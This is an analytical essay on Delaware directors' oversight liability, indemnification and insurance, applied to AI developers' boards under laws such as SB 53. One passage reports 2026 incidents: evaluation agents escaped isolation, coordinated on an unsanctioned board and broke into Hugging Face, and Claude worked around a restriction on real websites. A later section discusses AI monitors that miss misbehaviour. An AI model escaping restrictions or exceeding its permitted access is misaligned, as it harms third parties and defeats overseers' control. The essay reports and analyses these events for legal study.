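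The decision will matter even if the directors win. Judges wrote most of the law on red flags and missing systems when they were required to assume that the complaint was true. Cook has to decide how much evidence proves bad faith once the directors have testified, and what proof is needed to link a board's neglect to an outbreak. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks the pressure on Delaware from companies leaving for other states is also a consideration. Lipton suggests the case lets the court explain what boards must do while setting the standard for liability at such an extreme level "that it has no real bite".

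### Which trial was first

Scott+Scott calls the Meta case the first oversight case to go to trial, while Bloomberg Law repeatedly says Blue Bell was the first. Both descriptions are defensible. Meta's trial opened seven months earlier but ended in a settlement after only a day. Blue Bell's was the only one of the two in which the judge heard all the evidence.

An older and much smaller case complicates both claims. In *ATR-Kim Eng Financial Corp. v. Araneta* (2006), Strine held after a trial that two directors of a private holding company had breached their duty of loyalty because they made no effort to monitor the controlling shareholder, who had stripped the company of its assets. Lawyers seldom count the case because the two directors were subordinates who did what the controlling shareholder wanted, unlike the board of a large company that misses a safety problem. Still, it shows that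 a plaintiff can win such a claim at trial when the neglect is total and someone on the board is taking the company's property.

### Who is allowed to pay

If a judge orders a director to pay the company $20 million, the director will want someone else to cover it. Companies often promise to indemnify their directors, meaning to reimburse what a lawsuit costs them. But in a derivative suit the company is also the one receiving the money, so reimbursing the director would return the $20 million the director had just paid.

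Section 145 of Delaware's corporation statute prevents this by treating derivative suits differently from suits by outsiders. In both, the director must have acted in good faith to qualify for indemnification.

| What the director has to pay | Suit by an outsider, such as a customer | Derivative suit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' fees | The company may reimburse them | The company may reimburse them, but if the court finds the director liable to the company, only with the court's permission |
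| A settlement | The company may reimburse it | The company may not reimburse it |
| A judgment | The company may reimburse it | The company may not reimburse it |

The company can also pay a director's lawyers during the case, provided the director promises to repay the money if it turns out that the company was not allowed to pay. This is valuable in a case that lasts seven years.

The same section lets a company buy insurance for its directors and officers even against liabilities that it could not reimburse itself, and this insurance covers most of those liabilities. The part of directors' and officers' insurance that pays individuals when the company can't is called Side A coverage. The company pays the premiums, so its shareholders indirectly bear some of the cost of protecting the people they might sue.

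These policies normally exclude deliberate fraud and knowing violations of the law, but usually only after a court has made a final finding that the director committed them. A settlement involves no such finding, so the insurer ordinarily still has to pay. A judgment that a director acted in bad faith might allow the insurer to refuse to pay, depending on how the policy and the judgment are worded.

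Blue Bell's leaders went to trial without directors and officers (D&O) insurance. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) contrasts them with the many companies whose insurers have paid to settle oversight claims. Blue Bell tried to use its general liability policies instead, which are meant for accidents such as a customer's fall. The insurers went to court, and in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in their favor. Elrod (2023), who wrote the court's opinion, found that the shareholder suit did not allege an "occurrence", roughly an accident, and did not seek damages because of bodily injury. Although three people had died, the suit was derivative and sought only the company's losses, so the policies did not cover it.

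The duty to oversee has been established law since 2006, and a director is liable only for knowingly neglecting it. *Blue Bell Meltdown Serves Up a Double Dip of Danger for Directors* (Deeken, 2024) therefore overstates the risk when it suggests that directors may have "no greater nightmare" than liability for a duty they didn't know about, with neither indemnification nor insurance to cover it. Being uninsured is a real danger, though, because even a director who wins could face large legal bills if the company can't afford to pay them.

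### How often directors pay themselves

*Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, is the best-known research on this. It found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies, meaning those who were not also executives, had paid anything from their own pockets. In the two most famous, Enron and WorldCom, the companies had gone bankrupt and the losses were far larger than the insurance.

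They argued that an outside director pays only when several unusual things happen together. The company usually has to be insolvent or legally unable to pay on the director's behalf, the insurance has to be missing or too small, and the plaintiffs have to want the director's own money enough to hold out for it. Most plaintiffs would rather take the insurer's money and end the case.

The count covers all kinds of lawsuits and ends long before the recent oversight cases. It may also miss payments the parties kept quiet. But insurance, the main reason the number is low, is still in place at most large companies. Blue Bell's case is unusual because it already meets two of the three conditions. The company cannot reimburse a judgment in a derivative suit, and there is no directors' insurance. If the estate wins anything close to $346 million, the defendants could owe far more than most people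 could ever pay.

### Why both sides settle

Insurance affects the choice between settlement and trial. Suppose a shareholder has a 10% chance of winning a $1 billion judgment for the company. The claim would be worth $100 million if the directors could pay in full. But they have only $50 million between them, and their insurance pays at most $200 million. The company could collect no more than $250 million, so the claim is worth $25 million. If the insurer can refuse to pay after a finding of bad faith, the company could collect only the directors' $50 million, and the claim would be worth $5 million.

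A $60 million settlement paid by the insurer is better for the company than either alternative. It is also better for the directors, since a trial carries a 10% risk of ruining them. The insurer has the least reason to agree, because after a trial it might owe only legal fees. But an insurer that rejects a reasonable offer within the policy's limit risks being sued by the directors if they then lose at trial.

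The defendants' ability to pay mattered less in the Meta case, because Zuckerberg could have covered a judgment of several billion dollars. The shareholders had more reason to worry about proving their claims. Settling spared Zuckerberg, Sandberg, Andreessen and others from testifying. Charles Elson, a retired law professor who sits on Blue Bell's board and its litigation committee, said a trial would also have drawn attention to Meta's part in recent changes to Delaware's corporate law, which he thought "didn't look good for the company".

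Boeing's directors settled much earlier. On September 7, 2021, Zurn refused to dismiss the suit over the 737 MAX crashes, and the two sides signed a settlement that November, which the court approved in March 2022. News reports at the time said the directors' insurers would pay the whole $237.5 million. Besides creating the board's safety committee, Boeing agreed to set up an internal safety organization that would report to both the committee and the chief engineer, as Zurn recounts in the later door plug opinion. These terms were much closer to the subject of the lawsuit than Meta's.

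Cencora, formerly AmerisourceBergen, recovered $111 million in the settlement over suspicious opioid shipments. Bloomberg Law cites this settlement and Meta's as signs that oversight claims have become an expensive concern for companies. Insurers bear most of the expense, however, and the settlements are small compared with the underlying losses. Boeing's $237.5 million settlement, for example, is about a tenth of the penalty and compensation it had agreed to pay in its 2021 criminal case alone.

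None of these payments proves that a director did anything wrong. Defendants who settle normally deny the accusations, and the judge who reviews the deal asks only whether the company is getting a fair price for the claim it gives up. A fair price depends on the possible damages and who can pay, as well as on the evidence, so a weak claim for $7 billion can settle for more than a strong claim for $50 million.

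## A claim against the board of an AI developer, step by step

As of June 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reported this on May 14, and less than four weeks later Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, knew of no final decision. Coleman and colleagues expect Delaware's judges to apply the existing rules to such a claim "without modification". If they are right, the cases about ice cream, aircraft and overdraft fees already largely show how a claim would fare.

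### The suits so far

In the closest Delaware case, a shareholder accused a telecommunications company of failing to stop its parent from centralizing customer data to train AI. The judge dismissed the suit at the demand stage, according to Law360's *Delaware vice chancellor shareholder does not show presuit demand was futile* (2024).

Shareholders have since filed at least two suits in California about how companies train their models. In August 2026, one accused Apple's leaders of knowingly using copyrighted material, as Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports. Delaware's rules don't govern that claim because Apple is a California corporation, but they do govern *Rosen v. Pichai*, which a shareholder of Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed on November 11 against ten directors and three other executives. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others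 over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 74-page complaint alleging that Google trained its models on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices. The complaint also alleges that Alphabet overpaid when it bought back $169.6 billion of its shares, because investors did not know about the legal risk. Alphabet had not responded by late November.

The complaint accuses the defendants of "adopting and implementing an unlawful business strategy", which resembles the claim in *Massey* that directors may not have a company break the law for profit. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that the complaint also describes a "tidal wave of litigation" by creators as a warning the board ignored. The claim is weakest on whether the directors knew the strategy was illegal. Courts are still working out when training on copyrighted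 work is lawful, and directors can honestly believe lawyers who tell them that the company's training is. The allegation about pirated books is stronger, because in 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

Shareholders had good reason to start with copyright. Copyright law is binding, it provides for large damages, and authors and artists had already sued. A shareholder complaining about a model's safety has much less to support a claim.

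### Who could sue whom

Four of the five largest American developers are Delaware companies.

| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | A trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively elect the other three |
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors |
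| Alphabet | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Two founders hold about half of the votes |
| Meta | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Texas corporation | Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes |

SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs its directors' duties. Since 2025, Texas has let many companies, including listed ones, refuse derivative suits by anyone who holds less than a set percentage of the stock, up to 3%. Delaware has no minimum for an ordinary oversight claim, so someone with a single share of Alphabet, a Delaware company, can bring one.

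Anthropic became much easier to sue in November 2026, when it sold shares to the public. Investors bought 1.127 billion ordinary shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of stock with no general voting rights. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, also in nonvoting shares. Shareholders don't need a vote to bring a derivative suit, but these companies are unlikely to bring one, because most of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity and suing its directors would endanger a good customer.

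Under section 327 of Delaware's corporation statute, a derivative plaintiff must have owned shares when the wrong happened. Public shareholders who bought Anthropic stock on November 19 therefore generally can't sue over anything the board did that summer, though an employee or early investor who held shares at the time could.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust is a body of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. No ordinary shareholder has that power. If the trustees concluded that the old board had neglected safety, they could install four directors willing to have the company sue. Nobody would then have to show demand futility. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and considers it "a good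 governance body, not an AI safety body".

### What public benefit status changes

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may protect the public only as a means to long-term value for shareholders. But Section 365 of the state's corporation statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. At Anthropic, that benefit is building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long term.

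An Anthropic director can therefore vote to delay a profitable model because it might hurt strangers, without having to argue that the delay will eventually pay off. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who argues that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the platform. A public benefit corporation's board could have weighed that concern against the price.

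The statute does much less to compel directors who don't want to strike such a balance:

- It gives the public no right to sue. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by what the company does.
- It protects balancing decisions. A director satisfies the duty with a decision that is informed, free of personal conflict and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.
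- It largely removes damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of an exculpation clause if the director had no conflict of interest.
- It sets a minimum holding. Under section 367, plaintiffs who want to enforce the balancing duty must own 2% of the shares, or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares. A pension fund could easily afford that, but few individuals could. For an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs need $10 billion of stock, so perhaps only its largest investors could bring a claim.

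The minimum shareholding applies to suits that enforce the balancing duty. A claim that directors ignored lawbreaking concerns their ordinary duty of loyalty, so a shareholder with one share should still be able to bring it. Defendants might answer that a complaint about AI safety is really about balancing, particularly if the conduct was legal. A careful plaintiff would therefore base the complaint on the violation of a statute and say little about the company's effect on humanity.

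OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule on safety and security. In 2025 Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring on the condition that, on these matters, directors consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. This makes it harder for the board to defend skipping a safety measure for the sake of revenue. It is less clear what a shareholder could do about such a decision, because it might not have cost the company anything.

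### Which AI safety rules are binding

Since courts rarely let an oversight claim proceed without a violation of positive law, a plaintiff has to find a binding rule that the developer broke. Until recently, almost no binding rules addressed the dangers of advanced models. Developers made voluntary commitments and published safety frameworks, which describe the tests they will run and the precautions they will take. In Delaware, breaking such a promise supports an oversight claim little more than SolarWinds' failure to follow industry guidance on cybersecurity did.

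Three laws have begun to change this.

| Law | Timing | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 1, 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
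| The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Makers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents |

SB 53 matters most for an oversight claim because it turns some voluntary promises into law. Its framework duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If the framework promises that outside experts will test every new model and the company skips a test, it has violated a statute as well as its own policy. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A Delaware plaintiff must show that the violation occurred but doesn't need the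 right to enforce the statute.

The developer still decides most of what the law will hold it to. SB 53 lists subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risks, but doesn't say how safe a model has to be. A company that only promises to "consider" outside testing gives a future plaintiff very little to use against it. It can also weaken an existing promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is unusual for positive law, since a company normally can't rewrite the rules it has to follow, as Blue Bell could not with the rules about listeria.

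The EU's rules impose some duties that the company does not set for itself, but they are broad enough that a board can honestly disagree with a regulator about whether it has sufficiently reduced a "systemic risk". Such a disagreement is not bad faith. The duty to report a serious incident is easier to break knowingly. The reasoning in *Massey* is not limited to American law, although the best-known surviving claims have all involved American rules.

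### What the 2026 incidents would add to a complaint

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. In October, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

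Four advocacy groups had already sued five developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July break-in until days later, and that several developers later investigated thousands of similar events. The groups are not shareholders, and they want a court order rather than money for the companies.

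These public facts don't show what any director knew. For a claim about the July break-in, a shareholder would need evidence such as an earlier report to OpenAI's board that the company's isolation measures did not work. If managers learned of the attack days late, as the groups allege, the directors can't have been ignoring it during those days. The delay suggests poor monitoring, which by itself is only a failed control.

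The incidents are more useful as warnings about later ones. By the autumn, the directors of every large developer could read about agents escaping their restrictions. If agents at one of these companies broke into a bank next year, and the minutes showed that the board had never asked whether the company's own restrictions worked, the directors could hardly testify that they had never thought of the danger. The plaintiff would still have to show that the new break-in resembled the old one and broke the law, which might be difficult. Hacking statutes generally require intent, and it is unsettled whether a company intends what its agents do without instructions.

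A plaintiff might also quote the developers' own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, according to the advocacy groups' complaint. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company's registration statement contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a reference to "existential risks to humanity". Statements like these would make it very hard for a board to deny that safety is a mission-critical risk. They are too general to be red flags, though, because by Zurn's reasoning in the Boeing case, a director does not learn from them that the company is breaking a particular rule.

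Whether safety is central also depends on the company. Anthropic sells little besides AI models, much as Blue Bell sold little besides ice cream. Alphabet also runs a search engine, a video site and an advertising business, so its directors could more plausibly say they had never heard about one team's testing.

### Two boards and one break-in

Suppose a company sells AI agents that write and run software. It is an ordinary Delaware corporation with ten directors, listed shares and an exculpation clause, and it is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full. In its framework, the company promises that staff will review every alert about an agent's behavior within 24 hours. From January on, it breaks this promise. In June, agents that had set off several unread alerts break into a payments company's systems. The developer pays $300 million in compensation and a $1 million penalty, and loses contracts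 worth $100 million.

In one version, the developer, Alder, has a safety committee of four directors that meets every month. In March, managers tell the committee that staff are reviewing only 70% of alerts on time, and they present a plan to hire more reviewers and reduce false alarms. By May, staff are reviewing 80% on time. The other six directors receive a quarterly summary that marks the backlog yellow.

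In the other version, the company is called Birch. The board has no safety committee and no schedule for discussing safety, and managers have no instructions to report on it. In February, the head of compliance asks to speak at a board meeting. She explains that the company stopped reviewing alerts in January, which violates California law. To resume the reviews, it would have to delay a new model by two months and lose $80 million in profit. Six directors vote to wait until after the July launch, and four vote against.

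| Obstacle | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| A violation of positive law | Yes, because the company did not follow its framework | Yes, for the same reason |
| No system of oversight | Fails, because the committee meets and receives reports | Probably survives, because safety is central and one uninvited warning is not a system |
| Ignored red flags | Fails, because managers were working on the backlog | Survives, because the directors knew of the violation and let it continue |
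| Deference to business decisions | Protects the choice of how fast to hire reviewers | Does not protect a decision to keep breaking the law |
| Exculpation clause | Covers the directors if they were careless | Does not cover bad faith |
| Demand | Not excused, because no director faces likely liability | Excused, because six of the ten directors do |

Alder's shareholders would lose at the first motion. The committee knew that the company was breaking the law, but Boeing's directors also knew about a problem, which was that workers were incorrectly stamping manufacturing steps. Zurn found no bad faith there, because managers kept trying to fix the problem. Alder's directors have a better record, since their numbers were improving. The shareholders could argue that a sensible board would have taken agents offline until staff caught up, but that criticizes the remedy and shows gross negligence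 at most.

The case would be closer if the framework also promised to cut off agents' internet access whenever reviews fell behind. If the committee knew about the promise and kept the agents online to avoid losing customers, its conduct would resemble that of Regions Bank's directors, who allegedly kept collecting illegal fees while they looked for other revenue. But the plaintiff needs five directors and the committee has only four members, so the summary to the rest of the board would have to mention the broken promise as well as the backlog.

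Alder's records also help it. Coleman and colleagues consider minutes worthless as a defense if they record only that the technology chief "provided an update," and contrast them with minutes that record the directors' questions and a deadline for answers. They also warn that the business judgment rule does not protect directors who "rubber-stamp" management's technical assessments. This warning overstates the directors' personal risk, because accepting a report without thinking is usually only careless, and the charter excuses carelessness.

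Birch's six directors made much the same choice as a mine operator who pays a fine instead of ventilating the mine. Following the law would have cost $80 million, and the penalty was $1 million. The decision looked profitable for shareholders, but that is no defense. If the compliance chief had not mentioned the law, and the board had voted to launch in July with a stretched staff, the directors would probably have been safe. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) presents the ruling as reassuring for companies that set ambitious targets in good faith and monitor them, and a launch date is such a target.

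The shareholder would learn of the vote by inspecting the minutes. The shareholder could also inspect the compliance chief's slides, because the 2025 amendment still allows inspection of material the board received "in connection with actions taken", and the vote was such an action. But if a company lawyer had given the warning as legal advice, the company could have claimed privilege, which Delaware's courts set aside for shareholders only when they show good cause.

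Birch's shareholders could still lose in several ways. If two of the six directors resign after the break-in and the company replaces them before anyone sues, only four of the ten have a conflict and the suit fails. Even if it survives, a special litigation committee might later end it. At trial, the plaintiff would have to prove that a reviewer who read the alerts would have recognized the danger and stopped the agents in time. The damages would also be smaller than the cost of the break-in. A board that complied would have spent the $80 million anyway, so the violation cost the company about $321 million.

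Birch's directors also had a lawful way to do nearly the same thing. In February they could have changed the framework to promise reviews "as resources permit", published the change with a justification, and then voted to launch on time. The alerts would still have gone unread and the agents would still have broken in, but the company would have been complying with its framework from then on, and a shareholder could only have criticized a business decision. The publication requirement would have made the change uncomfortable, since customers, journalists and the attorney general could all read the new wording, but the change would not have been a breach of loyalty.

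If Birch were a public benefit corporation, the vote to keep breaking the law would be just as disloyal. But a shareholder with $2 million of stock could also challenge the rewritten framework, arguing that the board had not balanced profit against the safety of outsiders. Minutes showing that the directors discussed both would probably defeat that claim. Even if the directors had forgotten about outsiders, the charter would normally protect them from damages as long as they had no conflict of interest, though the shareholder might get a court order telling the board to do the balancing.

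### When an AI system does the watching

A company with many thousands of AI agents can't have people review all their actions, so it is likely to use other AI systems to decide which behavior deserves an alert. Law professor Pierluigi Matera examines this kind of monitoring in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, March 2026). He argues that AI doesn't change the legal standard for oversight, but does change how people prove that directors met it or didn't.

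A bank might use a model to look for money laundering, and the model determines which transactions anyone hears about. If it misses a crime, the directors have not acted in bad faith because, as Matera (2026) puts it in *Algorithmic Oversight*, "a board cannot consciously disregard a signal that never appears". But directors may receive signs that the monitoring system itself is failing. Its accuracy may decline as conditions change, or it may report nothing while regulators and whistleblowers report many problems. Matera calls such signs "second-order red flags" and thinks that directors who ignore them could be liable.

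Directors need to know where the company relies on the model, have someone check it periodically, and make sure that bad news can reach them, but they don't have to understand how the model works. Delaware's statute lets directors rely in good faith on officers and experts, though Matera warns that blind reliance may not protect them. Where AI is central to a company's compliance or operations, Matera would treat it as a mission-critical risk. Officers who work close to the monitoring system have to pass on credible warnings.

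Matera is probably right about the standard, since nothing in the case law suggests that judges will stop requiring bad faith because the subject is AI. Automated monitoring could also protect directors very well because of the point about missing signals. Reassuring reports from an AI system have the same legal effect as the innocent explanations from Corcept's managers, which helped to clear the directors.

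The idea of second-order red flags is harder to reconcile with recent decisions. Matera writes that liability in *Stone* depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations, but the court dismissed the claim against the directors, partly because no warnings had reached them. The Boeing ruling, five months after Matera's posts, is a more serious problem for the idea. Boeing's directors heard that incorrect stamping had not meaningfully improved, which is good evidence that a control isn't working, but Zurn did not consider it a red flag.

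Suppose Alder's monitoring model starts producing half as many alerts. The agents may be behaving better, or the model may have stopped detecting misbehavior. A board that hears about the drop and doesn't ask which it is has been careless. But a court would probably not infer bad faith unless someone had told the directors that the monitor was broken and that the law required a working one. SB 53 can create that requirement. If the developer's framework promises effective monitoring, directors who know that the monitor has failed also know of a violation. Matera's argument is therefore strongest at companies that have made specific promises about monitoring.

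Matera also expects AI to generate "richer records" for courts to examine. A developer's logs might show exactly when an agent misbehaved and who saw the alert. But those logs normally stay with management, so shareholders would rarely see them before discovery. The logs are more likely to help prosecutors or people suing over their own injuries.

### When the public bears the loss

The break-in at the payments company was expensive for the developer because it had to compensate the victim. Suppose instead that a criminal uses Birch's model to write malicious software that shuts down hospitals, causing them and their patients $3 billion in losses. A court holds the criminal responsible, not Birch, but Birch still loses $20 million in legal fees and canceled contracts. Even if Birch's directors knowingly left out a safeguard that the law required, the company's claim against them is worth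 at most about $20 million.

The claim might fail before that point. In the SolarWinds case, Glasscock doubted that a crime by outsiders is closely enough connected to a board's neglect, and there the company was at least a victim of the hackers who used its software. Here the injured people are strangers to the company. The value of an oversight claim therefore depends on whether tort law makes developers pay for what other people do with their models, which courts have barely begun to decide.

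A much larger disaster, with liability of say $200 billion, could bankrupt the developer. The demand rule would then no longer protect the directors. In the Teligent case, for example, Bonadurer reports that an administrator appointed under the bankruptcy plan brought the claims. Victims do not usually benefit from oversight claims, but here they could, because they would be among the creditors who share whatever the estate recovers.

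There would be very little to share. Suppose the directors own $30 billion of the developer's stock, which is now worthless, along with $500 million of other property and $300 million of insurance. If the estate wins and collects all of the other property and insurance, it recovers $800 million, or 0.4% of what the company owes. AI founders are among the few directors rich enough to pay a multibillion-dollar judgment, but much of their wealth may be in shares that a catastrophe would wipe out.

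Insurance can't fill a gap of that size. According to the advocacy groups' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could underwrite. A director can lose no more than everything they own, so they have as much to fear from a lawsuit over a $5 billion accident as from one over a $500 billion accident.

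## Could director liability be made to serve AI safety?

Directors almost never pay anything after an oversight suit, so the fear of a judgment gives them little reason to attend to safety. A suit can still affect them through the information it makes public, the terms of a settlement and the advice the company's lawyers give afterwards. These effects are probably too weak to make an AI developer more careful, but legislators and judges could strengthen them.

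### How oversight suits work without verdicts

Shapira thinks critics who look only at what directors pay misunderstand how Delaware law deters people. Insurance can't cover the stress of testifying under oath, or the embarrassment when a judge describes a director's failings in public. Directors can suffer both in a case they eventually win.

The company's reputation may suffer too. When bad news breaks, customers have to guess whether it reflects an honest mistake or deeper problems, and knowing what the people at the top knew helps them judge. Shareholders in an oversight suit look for the same information. Blue Bell handled the press well after its listeria outbreak, and by 2016 it was again the country's fifth-largest ice cream maker. After Strine's 2019 opinion, reporters returned to the story and wrote about the board's disregard for food safety. Shapira shows that the coverage changed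 but does not show that customers left.

Board documents can also distinguish one company from its competitors. If every company in an industry faces the same accusation, customers have no better alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents evade restrictions in 2026, and a customer choosing between developers would want to know whose directors had taken the problem seriously. But reputational pressure protects the people a company might harm only if its customers care about them. Blue Bell's customers were themselves at risk, whereas a bank that rents coding agents may stay with its developer even after a criminal uses the same model against a hospital.

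The effect on boards' routines is easier to see. After *Marchand* and the rulings that followed, law firms sent clients memos urging boards to put compliance on the agenda and record what they discussed. Jane Goldstein, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told Shapira that directors used to leave documentation "to the lawyers" but now ask about it themselves. Directors who want a record that they discussed a danger have to ask someone for a report on it, and that person may have to investigate. Wells Fargo employees opened phony accounts in customers' names. The practice came up in several internal reviews, but the findings stayed scattered among separate business units. A board that had asked for a single report might have brought them together.

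CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Should Caremark Encompass?* describes much of the doctrine's force as "soft", because it works through norms and pressure from shareholders and others. Even Shiman, who thinks lawyers exaggerate the risk of liability, accepts that boards have changed their practices.

There is little evidence on whether the threat of liability makes directors oversee companies better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (2019) describes what happened after a Delaware Supreme Court ruling made suits against directors more likely. Some companies seem to have improved their oversight by changing who sat on the compensation committee, but the ruling reduced companies' value. Earlier studies found that value also falls when liability decreases, so the best level of liability may lie in between. These studies measured shareholders' gains and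 losses and did not measure how many accidents companies had.

### Why the threat may be too weak

*Outside Director Liability* finds that outside directors have rarely paid from their own pockets, and that most of the cases in which they did involved circumstances that should not recur at a company with a state-of-the-art insurance policy. Directors of a well-insured AI developer therefore mainly risk embarrassment, probably years later, while the cost of delaying a product is immediate.

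Thorough records can also protect directors without making a product any safer. Romanek, in *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case*, points out that they may even deter shareholders' lawyers from suing. Shapira replies that, according to research on decision-making, keeping records makes people less likely to neglect a subject and more likely to deliberate properly. This is most plausible for subjects a board would otherwise never discuss, and less so for one like airplane safety at Boeing, which the board already discussed at every meeting.

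Fear of liability may even discourage people from writing warnings down. Executives can avoid unwelcome information by leaving operational decisions to subordinates. Shapira thinks oversight law counteracts this, because judges may hold missing records against the directors. But a manager can keep a warning out of the records by putting a bland line about testing in the slides and describing the worst result over the phone. Shapira's argument also relied partly on shareholders being able to inspect directors' emails, which the 2025 amendment has made much harder.

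In later work, Shapira identifies another perverse incentive. Boeing's board created a committee on airplane safety after the second 737 MAX crash, and in 2021 the court treated this as a sign that the board had no system for monitoring safety before then. Directors who notice this may resist reforms after an accident and offer regulators a larger payment instead, since the money comes from shareholders.

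### Boeing's second failure as a test

Boeing's $237.5 million settlement was the largest ever in a Delaware oversight case, according to Romanek, and it came with extensive reforms. Less than two years after the court approved it, a door plug blew off a Boeing jet, which is some evidence that such settlements don't make companies safer.

The reforms changed what the board did, but in court their main effect was to protect the directors. Zurn recounts that the new safety committee met within a day of the accident and twice more that week, and that some members planned to join a factory inspection, which took place on January 18. But two years of committee meetings had not fixed the incorrect stamping, and the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken its promises.

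Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes the Boeing shareholders' theory that a company that fails again after promising reforms should face stiffer liability. The theory had some support in *Massey*, where Strine wrote that directors of a company with a record of repeat offenses "cannot take comfort in the appearance of compliance". Zurn dismissed the suit without adopting such a rule.

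One company's history can't show whether oversight settlements work. Nobody knows how many accidents Boeing would have had without the reforms. The Justice Department and the FAA had also imposed requirements in 2021, so the effect of the shareholders' settlement is impossible to isolate. The company had also replaced much of its workforce after the pandemic, and the defective rivets came from a supplier. The crashes killed 346 people and the blowout caused only minor injuries, but the difference may have been luck. A proper test would compare many companies that settled with similar ones that didn't, and there have been too few large settlements for that.

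### Changes that would help plaintiffs

Several changes could make oversight claims easier to bring, each by removing a different obstacle.

| Change | Obstacle it would reduce | Who could make it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put more safety practices into law | The need to show a violation of positive law | Legislatures | Rules may be vague or soon out of date |
| Require managers to report suspected violations to the board | Directors' ignorance of what went wrong | Courts or legislatures | Directors may receive too many reports |
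| Hold directors liable for gross negligence in monitoring compliance | Bad faith, exculpation and, indirectly, demand | Delaware's courts or legislature | Boards may spend too much on protecting themselves |
| Stop subtracting the profits of lawbreaking from damages | The lack of a loss to recover | Courts | Shareholders may benefit twice |
| Give shareholders wider access to records | The need for evidence before suing | Delaware's legislature | Companies face more expense and more weak claims |

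Legislators can put safety practices into law without changing corporate law, as California did when it required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Bubb and Cohen distinguish between sanctions and prices, which helps in judging such laws. A fine for running a red light is a sanction, because the state wants drivers to stop, not to decide whether the trip is worth the fine. A tax on each ton of pollution is a price, because companies may pollute as much as they are willing to pay for. A sanction makes sense when the state can identify the right conduct more reliably than it can estimate the harm from other conduct. The harm from an AI catastrophe is very hard to estimate, but legislators often don't know which precautions work either. California avoided having to choose the precautions by letting developers write their own rules, which also lets them write easy ones.

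Existing law may already cover more than it seems to. Arlen argues in *When Does Caremark Have Teeth?* that companies with risky products regularly mislead customers about the risks, and that a material misstatement breaks the law even if the risky practice doesn't. If learning the truth would drive away enough customers to ruin the company, the accuracy of those statements is a mission-critical legal risk that the board has to oversee. Arlen is writing about cybersecurity, but the argument would also apply to a developer that gave hospitals false assurances about what its AI agents could do. This approach requires no new statute, though companies might respond by saying less about safety.

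Arlen also writes that, for mission-critical legal risks, boards must require managers to report weaknesses in compliance and suspected violations to a designated committee, and directors must oversee any investigation themselves. In a separate chapter, Arlen calls for more precise duties of this kind, covering laws that matter especially to society as well as those that matter to the company.

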